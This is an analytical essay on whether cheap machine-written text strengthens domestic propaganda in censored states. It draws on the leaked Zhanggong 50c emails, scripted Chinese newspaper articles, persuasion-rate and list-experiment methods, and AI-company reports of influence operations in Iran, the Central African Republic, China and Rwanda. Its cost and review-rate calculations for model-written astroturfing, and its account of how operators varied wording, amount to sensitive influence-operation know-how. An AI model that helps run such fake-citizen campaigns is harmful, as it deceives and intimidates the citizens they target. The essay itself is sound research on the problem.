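# Does cheap machine-written text make authoritarian propaganda at home more effective?

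## How propaganda works in a censored state, and what could limit it

Propaganda is communication by a government or its agents meant to shape what citizens think or do. It can be true or false, and its source can be stated or hidden. Most governments produce some. A censored state can remove, block or punish most publication it dislikes, so the authorities who publish propaganda there also decide what may appear alongside it. China is the largest and best-studied example.

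For most of its history, propaganda needed people to write it. Language models can now do the writing at almost no cost. These are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, rewrite and classify text and answer questions. According to *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), even small models that anyone can download and run on ordinary computers can keep a consistent political voice across many topics and conversations. A provincial propaganda office would not need a large budget or a foreign company's permission to use one.

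It is less clear whether the regime gains much from nearly free text, since a government that runs the television stations and deletes its critics' posts already had many ways to spread its message. The gain depends on whether propaganda's total effect was limited by writing messages, getting people to read them, or getting people to believe or obey them. Making one stage easier changes little if another stage was the limit.

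### Who makes it, and where censorship comes in

In China the Communist Party's propaganda departments decide the official message and state media publish it, but much of the output comes from officials whose main job is something else. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts from the archive that officials had passed off as the opinions of ordinary people, a practice called astroturfing. More than 200 government agencies in the district, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the court, wrote 99.3% of the posts. Chinese internet users call such commenters the "50c party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan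 per post, but King and colleagues found no sign that they received any extra pay.

*Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread of producers on Douyin, China's main short-video platform. It identified 21,408 accounts affiliated with the party, including those of fire brigades and drug rehabilitation centres as well as newspapers and propaganda departments.

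The state also uses helpers who are not on its payroll. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova 2026), a review of the research, lists paid influencers, fake accounts, and "proxy media", which are outlets run by people with informal ties to the state but not formally owned by it. Russian propagandists have also used automation for years. Bots on Twitter repeated the lines on Ukraine that state-affiliated television was broadcasting.

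Talgatova classes all of this as production, and she argues that it forms one system with suppression, the effort to make information difficult or dangerous to find and spread. She adopts the political scientist Margaret Roberts's division of censorship into three methods: fear, friction and flooding. Fear works through punishment. Friction makes unwelcome information take slightly more time, money or effort to reach, for example through a slow connection or a blocked site that can only be opened with special software. Flooding means publishing so much other material that unwelcome information becomes harder to find or notice, which makes publishing itself a form of censorship. Private companies also do some of the suppressing. Russian media firms, for instance, have removed advertisements with anti-regime messages without any explicit order from the state.

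Deleting a complaint about a vaccination campaign does not persuade anyone to get vaccinated. Lu and colleagues argue more generally that a regime may want people to support a policy or mobilise behind it, and that however well it removes other voices, it still has to reach people with its own message. This is the main reason to think that a state with full control of its media could still have a use for more text, or better text.

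### Three aims, three tests

Much disagreement about whether propaganda "works" comes from people measuring different things. A government may want to change beliefs, divert attention, or show strength so that people comply, and a message can achieve one of these aims but not another.

The most familiar aim of propaganda is to persuade people. It works if those who received a message hold a more favourable view than otherwise similar people who did not. A patriotic film, for example, works if its viewers come away thinking better of the army.

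Propaganda that diverts attention can work without changing anyone's mind. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, in 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated an email about the events at 5:30 in the afternoon. By 8:00 that evening it had reported to the city authorities above it that it had produced hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. King and colleagues infer from such bursts, and from the near absence of argument in the posts, that the purpose was to change the subject. Their inference is persuasive, but to show that the posts succeeded, one would need to know whether ordinary users talked less about the riots than they otherwise would have.

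The third aim is to show that the state is powerful enough to say what it likes and make everyone listen. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, presenting their book *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023) at CDDRL, a Stanford University centre on democracy and development, argued that where elections do not constrain the ruler, propaganda serves to intimidate. The right test of this aim is behaviour, or at least willingness to act, such as whether fewer people say they would join a protest. Propaganda can pass this test and still lower people's opinion of the government. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang, 2018) reports an experiment in China in which willingness to protest and opinion of the government both fell, so a researcher who asked only about approval would have recorded a failure.

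### Production, attention, credibility

Three things could plausibly hold propaganda back, and each has a serious case behind it.

Machine-written text could help propagandists produce more by saving labour. King and colleagues looked hard for evidence that software had generated the Zhanggong posts, and concluded that a specific person had written each one. If an astroturfing campaign takes up the working hours of tax officials and court clerks, a machine that writes the posts eases a real limit on output. This argument is probably stronger for a poor autocracy with a small civil service than for China, where King and colleagues estimate that officials were already fabricating 448 million comments a year without such help.

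When a country had only a handful of channels, the state could seize them and be sure of an audience. Now it has to compete for attention. Lu and colleagues point out that the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, has more than 100 million followers on the platform Weibo, but any one post reaches only some of them. Controlling the recommendation algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because if a platform pushes the same official video to every user, many will swipe past it or spend less time on the platform. Lu and colleagues interpret the mobilisation of thousands of local accounts as the regime's response, with each account closer to a particular audience.

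A state can decide which news is available and still be unable to make people read it. China Media Project's *How China's Press Abandoned Its Readers* translates an essay by a user of the messaging platform WeChat, written after at least 14 newspapers had announced their closure since the start of that year. The writer blamed the papers themselves, saying they had replaced reporting with clickbait. The essay was soon removed from WeChat for violating "relevant laws". The papers had faced little competition from independent journalism. Chinese websites may republish news only from a list of approved sources, which had 1,456 entries in August 2025, as China Media Project also reported.

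Propaganda also has a credibility problem, because citizens of censored states generally know when the government is talking to them. Huang cites research from China, the Soviet bloc, Syria and the United Arab Emirates in which people recognised official messages and ignored, resisted or mocked them. He calls crude, openly political messages hard propaganda, and contrasts them with soft propaganda, which carries its politics inside entertainment, human interest or national pride. If readers discount anything with the government's name on it, they will discount a thousand more articles under that name too. Governments' use of astroturfing suggests that they see the problem, since posing as ordinary citizens makes sense only if a message works better when readers think a neighbour wrote it.

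Language models remove most of the cost of producing propaganda. They might also help with the other two limits, attention and credibility, by fitting messages to narrower audiences or making fake citizens more lifelike. Whether they do has to be tested, because cheaper text isn't necessarily more widely read or believed.

### Measuring persuasion

To compare messages, researchers need a measure that separates how many people a message reached from how well it worked on them. In *The Fox News effect* (2007), a study of an American cable channel's influence on elections, the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced one that has become standard. The persuasion rate is the share of people who change their view or behaviour because of a message, among those who received it and did not already agree. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, give the formula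 as:

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here *f* is the persuasion rate in percent. *T* is the treatment group, the people the sender targets, and *C* is a control group of comparable people the sender doesn't target. The two *y* terms are the shares of each group who end up doing or believing what the sender wants, so *y_T − y_C* is the raw effect. The two *e* terms are the shares of each group who received the message, since some targets will miss it and some of the control group may come across it anyway. *y_0* is the share who would have agreed without the message, so *1 − y_0* is the share still open to persuasion. Researchers can rarely observe *y_0* directly and usually substitute *y_C*.

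The two corrections can matter a great deal. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises voter turnout by one percentage point, which looks small. But if only 10% of the target group received the letter and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 divided by 0.1 × 0.2, or 50%. This means the letter persuaded half of the people who received it and would not otherwise have voted.

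A persuasion rate is only as accurate as the estimate of the audience's size. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns whose cable systems carried it. They estimated that the channel had convinced 3 to 28% of its viewers, depending on how they counted the audience. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter that expands on the calculation, gives a baseline estimate of 4 to 8%.

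Another result in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey is a reason to expect less from text in particular. In a 1998 election in New Haven, Connecticut, canvassers who urged people in person to vote had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, compared with 1.0% for postcards with the same content. The wording therefore doesn't explain the difference, although urging people to vote in a democracy is quite different from praising a ruling party.

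### Why polls in autocracies mislead

The formula requires an accurate count of who agrees, which is hard to get in a censored state. *Making the List* notes that in the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6% of Chinese respondents reported "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government. Some of them surely meant it, but others may have worried about who would see their answers. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for stating a political view one does not hold, whether in public or to a pollster.

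The usual remedy is the list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without anyone knowing which individuals hold it. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) describe one they ran in Russia in January 2015. They randomly split a national sample of about 1,600 people in half. One half saw the names of three politicians and said how many they supported, without saying which. The other half did the same with a list that added Vladimir Putin. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference of 0.81 must come from adding Putin, so about 81% of respondents supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they did, but the gap between the two estimates was too small to distinguish from chance.

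The list method is less precise than asking directly. At 95% confidence, the direct question put Putin's support between 85 and 88%, while the list put it between 70 and 91%. The method also underestimates support, apparently because respondents undercount as a list gets longer, an error called artificial deflation. Frye and colleagues found this bias when they repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 and included placebo lists about people whom Russians have no reason to lie about. Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, scored 56% when the interviewer asked directly and 34% by list. The lists also put Putin 9 to 23 points below the direct question, a gap that could be mistaken for a surge in fear among respondents. On balance, Frye and colleagues judged that Putin was about as popular as the polls indicated, though they would not rule out some concealment.

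Survey figures on support for authoritarian regimes should be read with caution. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, pooled three decades of list experiments and found that people overstate their support for such regimes by about 14 percentage points on average. Estimates for China range from 4 points in 2012–13 to more than 25 in some later work on support for the Communist Party. Stated support in China is therefore probably higher than real support, but nobody has established by how much.

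When fear inflates reported support for a regime, it also distorts estimates of persuasion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a message reaches 80% of people and raises support by 2.4 points. If 70% supported the regime beforehand, the persuasion rate is 10%. If fear had pushed the measured starting point up to 90%, the same shift would imply a rate of 30%, because the pool of people left to persuade would look a third of its real size. Worse, a message that frightens people may lead more of them to profess support, and a direct survey would count this as persuasion.

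### A chain with invented numbers

Multiplying the quantities in the formula also helps show where cheap text could matter. In an invented example, a message reaches 80% of 1,000 citizens, 30% of those people do not already agree with it, and it changes the minds of 10% of that group. The message therefore persuades 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 24 people.

| Invented case | See the message | Do not already agree | Change their view | Converts per 1,000 |
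|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 30% | 10% | 24 |
| Everyone sees it | 100% | 30% | 10% | 30 |
| Message twice as persuasive | 80% | 30% | 20% | 48 |
| Hardly anyone sees it | 10% | 30% | 10% | 3 |

When a state already reaches 80% of citizens, reaching everyone would persuade only six more people, while doubling the persuasion rate would persuade 24 more. In the last row, the audience is only 10% of citizens, so attention is the main limit, and raising reach to 80% would multiply the number of people persuaded by eight. The volume of text is not a factor in this calculation. More text can help only by reaching people who would otherwise have missed the message, or by making the message more persuasive to those who see it. It may do neither if the audience has reached saturation, meaning that people have heard the message so often that one more exposure has no measurable effect.

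The starting point also includes the assumption that doubters are as likely as supporters to see the message, but they may well avoid state media. If overall exposure stays at 80% but consists of 680 of the 700 supporters and only 120 of the 300 doubters, the message converts 12 people. Doubling the persuasion rate would raise that to 24. Reaching everyone would raise it to 30, if the doubters who had stayed away are as easy to persuade as the rest. High average exposure can therefore make it seem that attention isn't a problem, even when most doubters don't see the message.

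The chain counts only the people propaganda persuades, so it leaves out some of propaganda's other effects. A flood of holiday greetings can bury news of a riot without changing anyone's mind, and a slogan that convinces nobody can still keep people off the streets. The chain also omits people whom a clumsy message turns against the government, who should be subtracted from the total.

It also leaves out the institutions that produce and carry the text. Talgatova counts journalists and activists among the targets of information control because they adjust what they publish in response to monitoring and sanctions. She regards the long-term effects on them as an open question. Officials also respond to incentives. The Zhanggong commenters sent copies of their posts to the propaganda office to claim credit for finishing their assignments, and the office reported to its own superiors. Cheaper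 text makes those reports easier to fill, whether or not anyone outside the government reads the posts.

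## Writing the text: how much states already produce and what models save

The Zhanggong emails, the fullest record of what one local propaganda office could write by hand, suggest that the district produced a great deal of text with very little work. If writing had been what limited propaganda, censored states should have been short of text before language models arrived.

### What the Zhanggong officials wrote

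The archive mixed screenshots, spreadsheets, slide shows and forwarded messages, and journalists had pulled out only a few examples. King and colleagues went through it partly by hand and partly with text-extraction software, and found 2,341 emails, of which 1,208 contained the text of fabricated posts. Earlier researchers had to guess which comments came from the government, sometimes by whether they sounded official, but in Zhanggong the officials' own reports identified the government's posts.

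King and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the archive was what they call cheerleading: patriotic slogans, tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and lines such as "I love China". Another 14% praised officials or policies without responding to anyone. None of the 200 random posts they read from the archive taunted foreign countries or argued a political case. They had shared the general view that 50c commenters argue with the government's critics. Ordinary users thought so too. In a sample of posts whose writers other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, 65% either taunted foreign countries or argued a political case.

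Officials might have reported only their blandest posts to the propaganda office. To check, King and colleagues downloaded 167,977 posts from 498 Weibo accounts that appeared in the emails. Cheerleading was less common in these posts than in the emailed ones, at 51%, and argument was more common but still made up only 6%. Most of the rest was praise or factual news about government programmes.

The posts also came in bursts. By King and colleagues' counts, eight bursts make up about 80% of the nearly two-year archive. The largest, of more than 18,000 posts, praised veterans and martyrs around Qingming, the April festival when families honour their dead. Others coincided with party meetings or followed a railway explosion in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The timing fits King and colleagues' view of the posts as a distraction, because Qingming has attracted protests and officials expect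 trouble around political meetings.

They also consider whether unmotivated propaganda workers were just doing what the propaganda system always does, but they think the bursts of posts are evidence against this. The Qingming burst is weaker evidence, since one would expect a routine campaign about dead heroes during a festival for the dead. Whichever explanation is right, most of the posts were easy to write.

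### From one district to 448 million posts

King and colleagues scaled up from the emails to the whole country in three steps.

| Scope | Calculation | Posts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked emails | Direct count over 365 days | 30,215 |
| All of Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 accounts | 154,216 |
| Jiangxi province | 0.531 posts per internet user × 20.1 million users | 10.65 million |
| China | 0.7255 posts per internet user × 617.6 million users | 448 million |

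The first step multiplies the count by five. It relies on what King and colleagues call exclusive accounts, which officials used almost only for government posts and advertisements. They classed an account as exclusive if it had commented on or forwarded something from the district government's Weibo page and had ten followers or fewer. The emails contained 202 such accounts, and they found 829 more by searching Weibo. They assumed that total posts exceeded leaked posts by the same ratio. Yet exclusive accounts carried only 1.57% of the leaked posts, so the fivefold increase depends on a small share of the evidence. Some of the 829 could also have belonged to ordinary residents with few followers.

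King and colleagues addressed that second worry with a survey. Posing as ordinary users, they sent private messages to suspected 50c accounts across China, complimented the owners on an inspiring comment and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the commenters already exposed by the emails and 19% of a random sample of other users. The close match between the first two figures is good evidence that most of the suspects were 50c commenters, although only 6.5% of the people contacted replied.

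The other two steps use different counts of Jiangxi's internet users. King and colleagues first estimate 20.1 million by applying national rates of internet use to the province, then divide by a lower figure of 14.68 million. This doesn't distort the estimate if internet use in Zhanggong fell short of the national urban rate by the same proportion. If Zhanggong matched the national rate, its 0.531 posts per user would imply about 328 million posts for China. Removing the fivefold step too would lower the total to about 64 million.

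Zhanggong is also only one of China's 2,862 county-level divisions, and it may not be typical. It was part of the Jiangxi Soviet, the communist enclave that Mao Zedong and other leaders established in 1931, which might explain why martyrs feature so heavily in its posts. To check, King and colleagues drew 100 random counties from the 1,338 whose propaganda departments had a similar online presence, and found that cheerleading made up 64% of posts from suspected accounts there. This supports their description of what officials write across China, but gives much less support to their estimate of how much officials write, which still comes from Zhanggong alone. That estimate could also be too low, since the Communist Youth League and the police may fabricate posts of their own.

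King and colleagues give no margin of error, but they set out their assumptions so that others can change them. Fortune (2016) reported that an earlier draft had put the total at 488 million. After that draft reached the press, *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the *People's Daily*, published an editorial defending public opinion guidance. Its one complaint about the research was that the team might have confused official posts with those of unauthorised groups. King and colleagues treat the editorial as tacit confirmation of their results. It does support the authenticity of the emails, but it doesn't confirm the total simply by not disputing it.

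The true total could plausibly be anywhere from tens of millions to several hundred million. Even the published estimate is small beside what ordinary people write. King and colleagues calculate that 212 million of the posts went to commercial sites, which carried about 80 billion posts a year. That is roughly one in 380. (The paper's own figure of one in 178 fits only if one counts all 448 million, including those on government sites.)

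### One article in many newspapers

Chinese officials also write newspaper articles, called scripted propaganda, that papers have to reprint with light changes. The articles look like the paper's own coverage, and the government publishes no list of them. Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, found them by the traces that orders to reprint leave.

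*Speaking with One Voice*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, describes how researchers identified scripted articles. They searched more than 11 million articles from 2012 to 2022 for clusters of similar text that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 local newspapers, then checked the clusters against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. The ten-paper threshold helps exclude articles that newspapers share voluntarily, because common syndicated material such as weather and football reports rarely reached that many papers at once. It would also miss scripts sent to only a few papers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search found 530,694 scripted articles, and traces some of them into AI training data.

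On 90% of days, the vast majority of party newspapers ran at least one script. The share of scripts among all articles in party papers rose from 6.1% in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022, but SCCEI reports that their share of front pages tripled, from 6.7% to 20.3% in 2021. On sensitive days, such as the opening of major political meetings, scripts sometimes made up more than half the articles in party papers. Commercial papers carried fewer scripts, but the share still passed 30% on key dates.

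Over the same decade, editors made fewer and fewer changes to the scripts they printed. This could explain part of the measured growth, because texts are easier to match when nobody has rewritten them. But it would be surprising if this alone had tripled the figure for front pages.

### Was uniformity a policy or a way to save work?

Chinese newspapers increasingly printed the official message in identical words, even though the state had journalists at dozens of papers who could have reworded it for their own readers. This trend counts against the idea that governments have been waiting for a machine that can write endless variations.

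Alternatively, papers may have copied scripts because it was cheaper than writing their own articles. SCCEI notes that the total number of articles in party papers fell over the period, and a paper that is losing staff has more reason to run a finished article. The falling total also means that the scripted share rose faster than the number of scripts. If these papers published 22% fewer articles in 2022 than in 2012, a rise in the share from 6.1% to 7.8% would mean no increase in the number of scripts. If papers copied to save money, a model that rewrites a script for each city at no cost should bring variety back.

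The choice of subjects fits this explanation badly. In commercial papers, scripts made up 40.6% of articles on diplomacy and about 20% of those on national politics, where wording is politically delicate, but about 1% or less of those on business, culture and lifestyle. An editor who only wanted to fill space with little work would copy stories on those last subjects, where a mistake has few political consequences. Moving a script from an inside page to the front doesn't save any writing either.

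Coverage of COVID-19 is further evidence that newspapers had spare capacity. In the first weeks of January 2020, according to SCCEI, 708 Chinese newspapers published fewer than 50 articles a day in total about the disease, nearly all of them scripted. On 21 January they published 1,250, and after the government locked down Wuhan two days later they published 10,000 to 15,000 a day, while the amount of scripted material held steady. Reporters could evidently write about the epidemic in volume once the political situation changed, so a lack of permission had probably limited coverage before then.

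The authorities show a similar preference for control online. They first issued their list of approved news sources in 2015 to curb the sharing of reports from unauthorised outlets, as China Media Project explains. Together, this evidence suggests that uniformity is mostly a policy and that saving labour is a secondary benefit. When papers print identical text, local editors can't get a leader's words wrong, and every reader and official can see what the party line is. The newspaper data stop in 2022, before models that could rewrite text cheaply were widely available, so this explanation can still be tested directly. If papers keep printing scripts word for word when a model could easily vary them, saving labour was not the main reason for the uniformity.

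Varied wording is useful for fake citizens, however, because a thousand supposedly independent people who post the same sentence reveal that they are fake. Models produce this variety more cheaply than people do.

### What the text costs

We can roughly estimate the possible saving on astroturfing. Suppose that China's officials do write 448 million posts a year, that each post is 60 tokens long, and that a model costs one dollar per million tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and companies charge for model use by the token. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) allowed 40 tokens for a short social media post, so 60 is generous. Suppose also that a person needs two minutes per post and earns five dollars an hour.

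| | Language model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Work for 448 million posts | 27 billion tokens | 15 million hours |
| Cost for 448 million posts | $27,000 | $75 million |
| Cost for Zhanggong's 154,216 posts | $9 | $26,000 |

The one-dollar price is a round assumption, but models would still be far cheaper than people at much higher prices. At Musser's 2023 price for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, of $60 per million tokens, the total would be $1.6 million. Long instructions for every post would multiply the cost several times, which would still leave it far below the cost of people.

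The cost estimate for human writers could easily be too low. Musser collected job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda firms and found wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. These imply an average cost of $0.44 a post, or nearly $200 million for 448 million posts.

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian firm that ran fake accounts on social media, had an estimated budget of about $10 million in 2014. Paying people to write China's output would cost more than seven times that budget, while generating it with a model would cost about 0.3% of the budget. The comparison is rough because the agency was a single company, and a national media system costs far more to run.

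The Chinese government also could not save most of the $75 million, because the writers are officials who already draw a salary. Fifteen million hours is the work of about 7,500 full-time employees, or fewer than three for each county-level division. In Zhanggong, the writing averaged about half an hour a week for each of the 200 or so agencies that took part. A language model could remove nearly all of that work, but most of the agencies would save little time.

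### People still have to check it

These sums assume that officials publish whatever the model writes. Musser thought this unlikely for most campaigns in 2023 and modelled a team in which a person reads each draft before it goes out. Machine drafts are cheaper than human writing when:

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so *w/L* is the cost of one human-written post. *IC* is the cost of generating one draft with the model, *α* is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. Because *IC* is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly that *α* must be larger than 1/*p*. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) gave an earlier version of this rule.

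If an official can review six drafts in the time it takes to write one post, and three-quarters of the drafts are usable, the official gets 4.5 posts instead of one, and the labour per post falls by 78%. Musser did not know how many drafts a person could review in that time (*α*), so he tried values from 2 to 10, based partly on studies of programmers who used AI. On average, a model began to save money when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, the cost per post fell by about two-thirds, and a highly reliable model could save up to 70%.

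Applying a two-thirds saving to the $75 million leaves about $25 million, nearly all of it wages for reading drafts. That is more than 900 times the $27,000 for the model, so dropping the review would save far more than any further cut in the price of tokens. Musser suggests that a campaign meant only to distract could do without review, since the quality of each post is unimportant, and gives the Chinese posts as an example. Models have also improved since 2023, but a Chinese official who would be blamed for a careless line about Tiananmen has good reason to keep checking the drafts.

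Musser warns that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the text they post, because platforms keep finding and removing the accounts. This applies less inside a censored state, where platforms have little reason to look for the government's accounts. In Zhanggong, officials created about eight accounts in an average month and 156 in February 2014, when Xi Jinping called on officials to guide online opinion more effectively.

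Some offices may not try to save labour. Musser contrasts private propaganda firms, which keep what they save, with scattered bureaucrats, who gain nothing from cutting costs and might even lose staff. China's system of part-time commenters is closer to the second type. A local official might still use a model to finish a dull assignment faster, even if the propaganda office never adopts one.

### Where writing could still be the limit

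Around 2013, the Chinese government had a large, literate civil service and asked it to write simple slogans. A government that has fewer officials or wants more difficult text could benefit much more from language models.

The evidence is mixed on whether poor governments would benefit most from language models. Their wages are low, so a model would save them less money, but they may lack enough people who write well and can keep a fake persona going. Using the sizes of data files that Twitter released between 2018 and 2021, Musser estimates that networks linked to Venezuela had posted 3.8 million inauthentic tweets and those linked to Cuba 2 million. Neither government needed a language model for that. However, some of the largest campaigns were already heavily automated, and many Egyptian and Saudi posts only repeated passages from the Quran. A model would save such campaigns little money,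 but it could make their posts much more varied and lifelike.

States are more clearly short of writers in minority languages, at least in principle. A ministry whose staff can produce ten thousand posts in the national language may have only a handful of officials who can write convincingly in the language of a border region, and clumsy grammar or a mistranslated idiom exposes a fake local. Musser expects models to avoid most such errors, though they may get the habits of a particular community wrong. Models also tend to be weakest in languages with little training text, so they may help least in the languages where officials most need them.

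Speed may also be a limit, because governments need more text at some hours than a yearly average suggests. At two minutes each, the 18,000 Qingming posts would have taken 600 hours, or three hours for each agency in Zhanggong. Officials can plan for a festival but not for a riot, though they can write slogans like those the office posted after the Shanshan riots without knowing what has happened. A model would help more if the government wanted detailed, consistent answers to rumours that changed every hour.

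Tailored replies are the strongest reason to think cheap text matters. The estimated 448 million posts a year come to less than one for each Chinese internet user in 2013. Sending every user one personal reply a week would take about 32 billion a year. At two minutes each, writing them would occupy more than half a million full-time workers and cost $5.4 billion. At the assumed price, a model could write them for about $1.9 million, plus the cost of reading what each person had said. No propaganda department could write that many replies by hand, or have people review them all if a model wrote them.

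It is less certain that the Chinese government would want to argue with its critics. Its commenters almost never replied to them, even on a small scale, and the Zhanggong office instructed commenters by email to promote stability "through positive publicity". King and colleagues conclude that the regime avoids arguments because changing the subject works better. But the commenters had other jobs to do, and a slogan was also much quicker to write than a good answer. If time was part of the reason, models that write replies quickly could lead the government to try arguments it had avoided.

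## What governments and their opponents have done with language models

Propagandists have used language models to write posts, plan campaigns, manage staff and imitate real people. The fullest records come from the companies that sell the models. When a company finds an account working for an influence operation, it closes the account and sometimes publishes a description of what the user asked for. Researchers who study social media see the resulting posts and sometimes how many people viewed them.

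### State institutions in Iran and the Central African Republic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's language model. One aimed to shape opinion at home and abroad through three Iranian accounts, each run by someone in or acting for a state propaganda institution. The users asked Claude for propaganda texts and much of the supporting work, including doctrine manuals, campaign plans, sets of fake personas and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic judges that this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office.

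The Iranians still needed people and money to distribute the material. One of the institutions, in Mashhad, ran a project that repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. The project relied on dozens of activists and paid for promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic also found that channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, were spreading the operation's content to readers inside Iran on Eitaa, a domestic messaging platform. Anthropic does not say how many people read it. Much of the output was for foreigners. The users worked in six languages, including Arabic, Urdu and Spanish, and planned to expand to 20.

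In the Central African Republic, Claude's text was more certain to reach an audience, because a radio station broadcast it. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used the model to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017. Most of the material Anthropic sampled supported the country's government and Wagner, or attacked France and the domestic opposition. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it. Anthropic concluded that the Russian state directed the operation, so it was foreign propaganda, but much of it praised the listeners' own government.

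The operator also used Claude to manage the station. The model drafted contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored journalists' articles on criteria that included their politics, and recommended which employees to keep. A manager could score a few articles by hand, but a model can score everything a newsroom produces, which could be more useful than the scripts to an outlet that doubts its own staff.

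### China's "cyber special operations"

Chinese police units seem to have kept large staffs even after they began using language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account belonging to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked it to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". According to one draft, 300 operators in the user's province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other drafts mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The posts counted in the drafts numbered in the millions on Chinese networks and in the tens of thousands abroad.

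The teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese language models that they could run on their own computers. They used AI for writing, translation, internal documents and monitoring people. These claims come from an official who was reporting to other officials and had reason to make the work look impressive. OpenAI could not confirm the staffing figures, but it matched several of the campaigns described to real posts. According to one report, for instance, operators had made up the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, and fake obituaries and photographs of a gravestone did circulate in 2023.

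The tactics help to explain why the teams needed so many people. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics, many of which involve little writing. Operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, worked with influencers, and put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives. Machine-written text does little to reduce the labour of harassing someone in person. The Zhanggong officials, by contrast, posted slogans, but they reported to a propaganda office, and their emails would not have covered the work of the police.

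The only figures on readership are for foreign platforms, where it was tiny. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments. When the operators attacked the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. OpenAI has no comparable figures for Weibo or WeChat, where the readers were Chinese citizens and the platforms had no reason to take the posts down. Harassment can also succeed without an audience. According to the user's reports, some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether, which would be a success for propaganda meant to intimidate.

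Private companies offer similar services. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) covers leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seems to have used AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Only Hong Kong is under Beijing's rule.

### Fake citizens in Rwanda and occupied Ukraine

In May 2024 a group of journalists published an investigation into the suspicious death of John Williams Ntwali, a Rwandan reporter who had criticised the government. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that promoted Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Wack's article in The Conversation, *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024), reports that at least 464 accounts had posted more than 650,000 messages since January. The accounts flooded discussion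 of the investigation with praise for the government, attacks on the reporters and unrelated posts about sports clubs. The operators used ChatGPT to vary the wording, and some carelessly posted their instructions to the model along with its answers.

If people had written all 650,000 messages at two minutes each, the work would have taken about 21,700 hours, or 22 full-time employees for six months. Even a poor government can hire that many people, so Rwanda could have run the campaign without a model, though ChatGPT probably made it cheaper and more varied.

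Hardly anyone responded to the posts. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) covers accounts that the company banned after the Clemson University researchers' report. None of the posts it found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. But some of the hashtags at times reached X's top ten trends in Rwanda, which would have put them in front of people who followed none of the accounts. Other users were posting the same hashtags, so the network was not solely responsible. Still, posting in volume could attract attention this way even if no single post interests anyone.

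Rwandans were only part of the intended audience. Most of the comments OpenAI saw were in English, and others were in French and Kinyarwanda. The network posted most often about the war in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers found that seven of the 20 most used hashtags attacked Congo's president, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Rwanda's own election was hardly in doubt, since Kagame had won more than 98% of the vote in 2017. Wack expected the government to use the posts as evidence that Kagame was popular.

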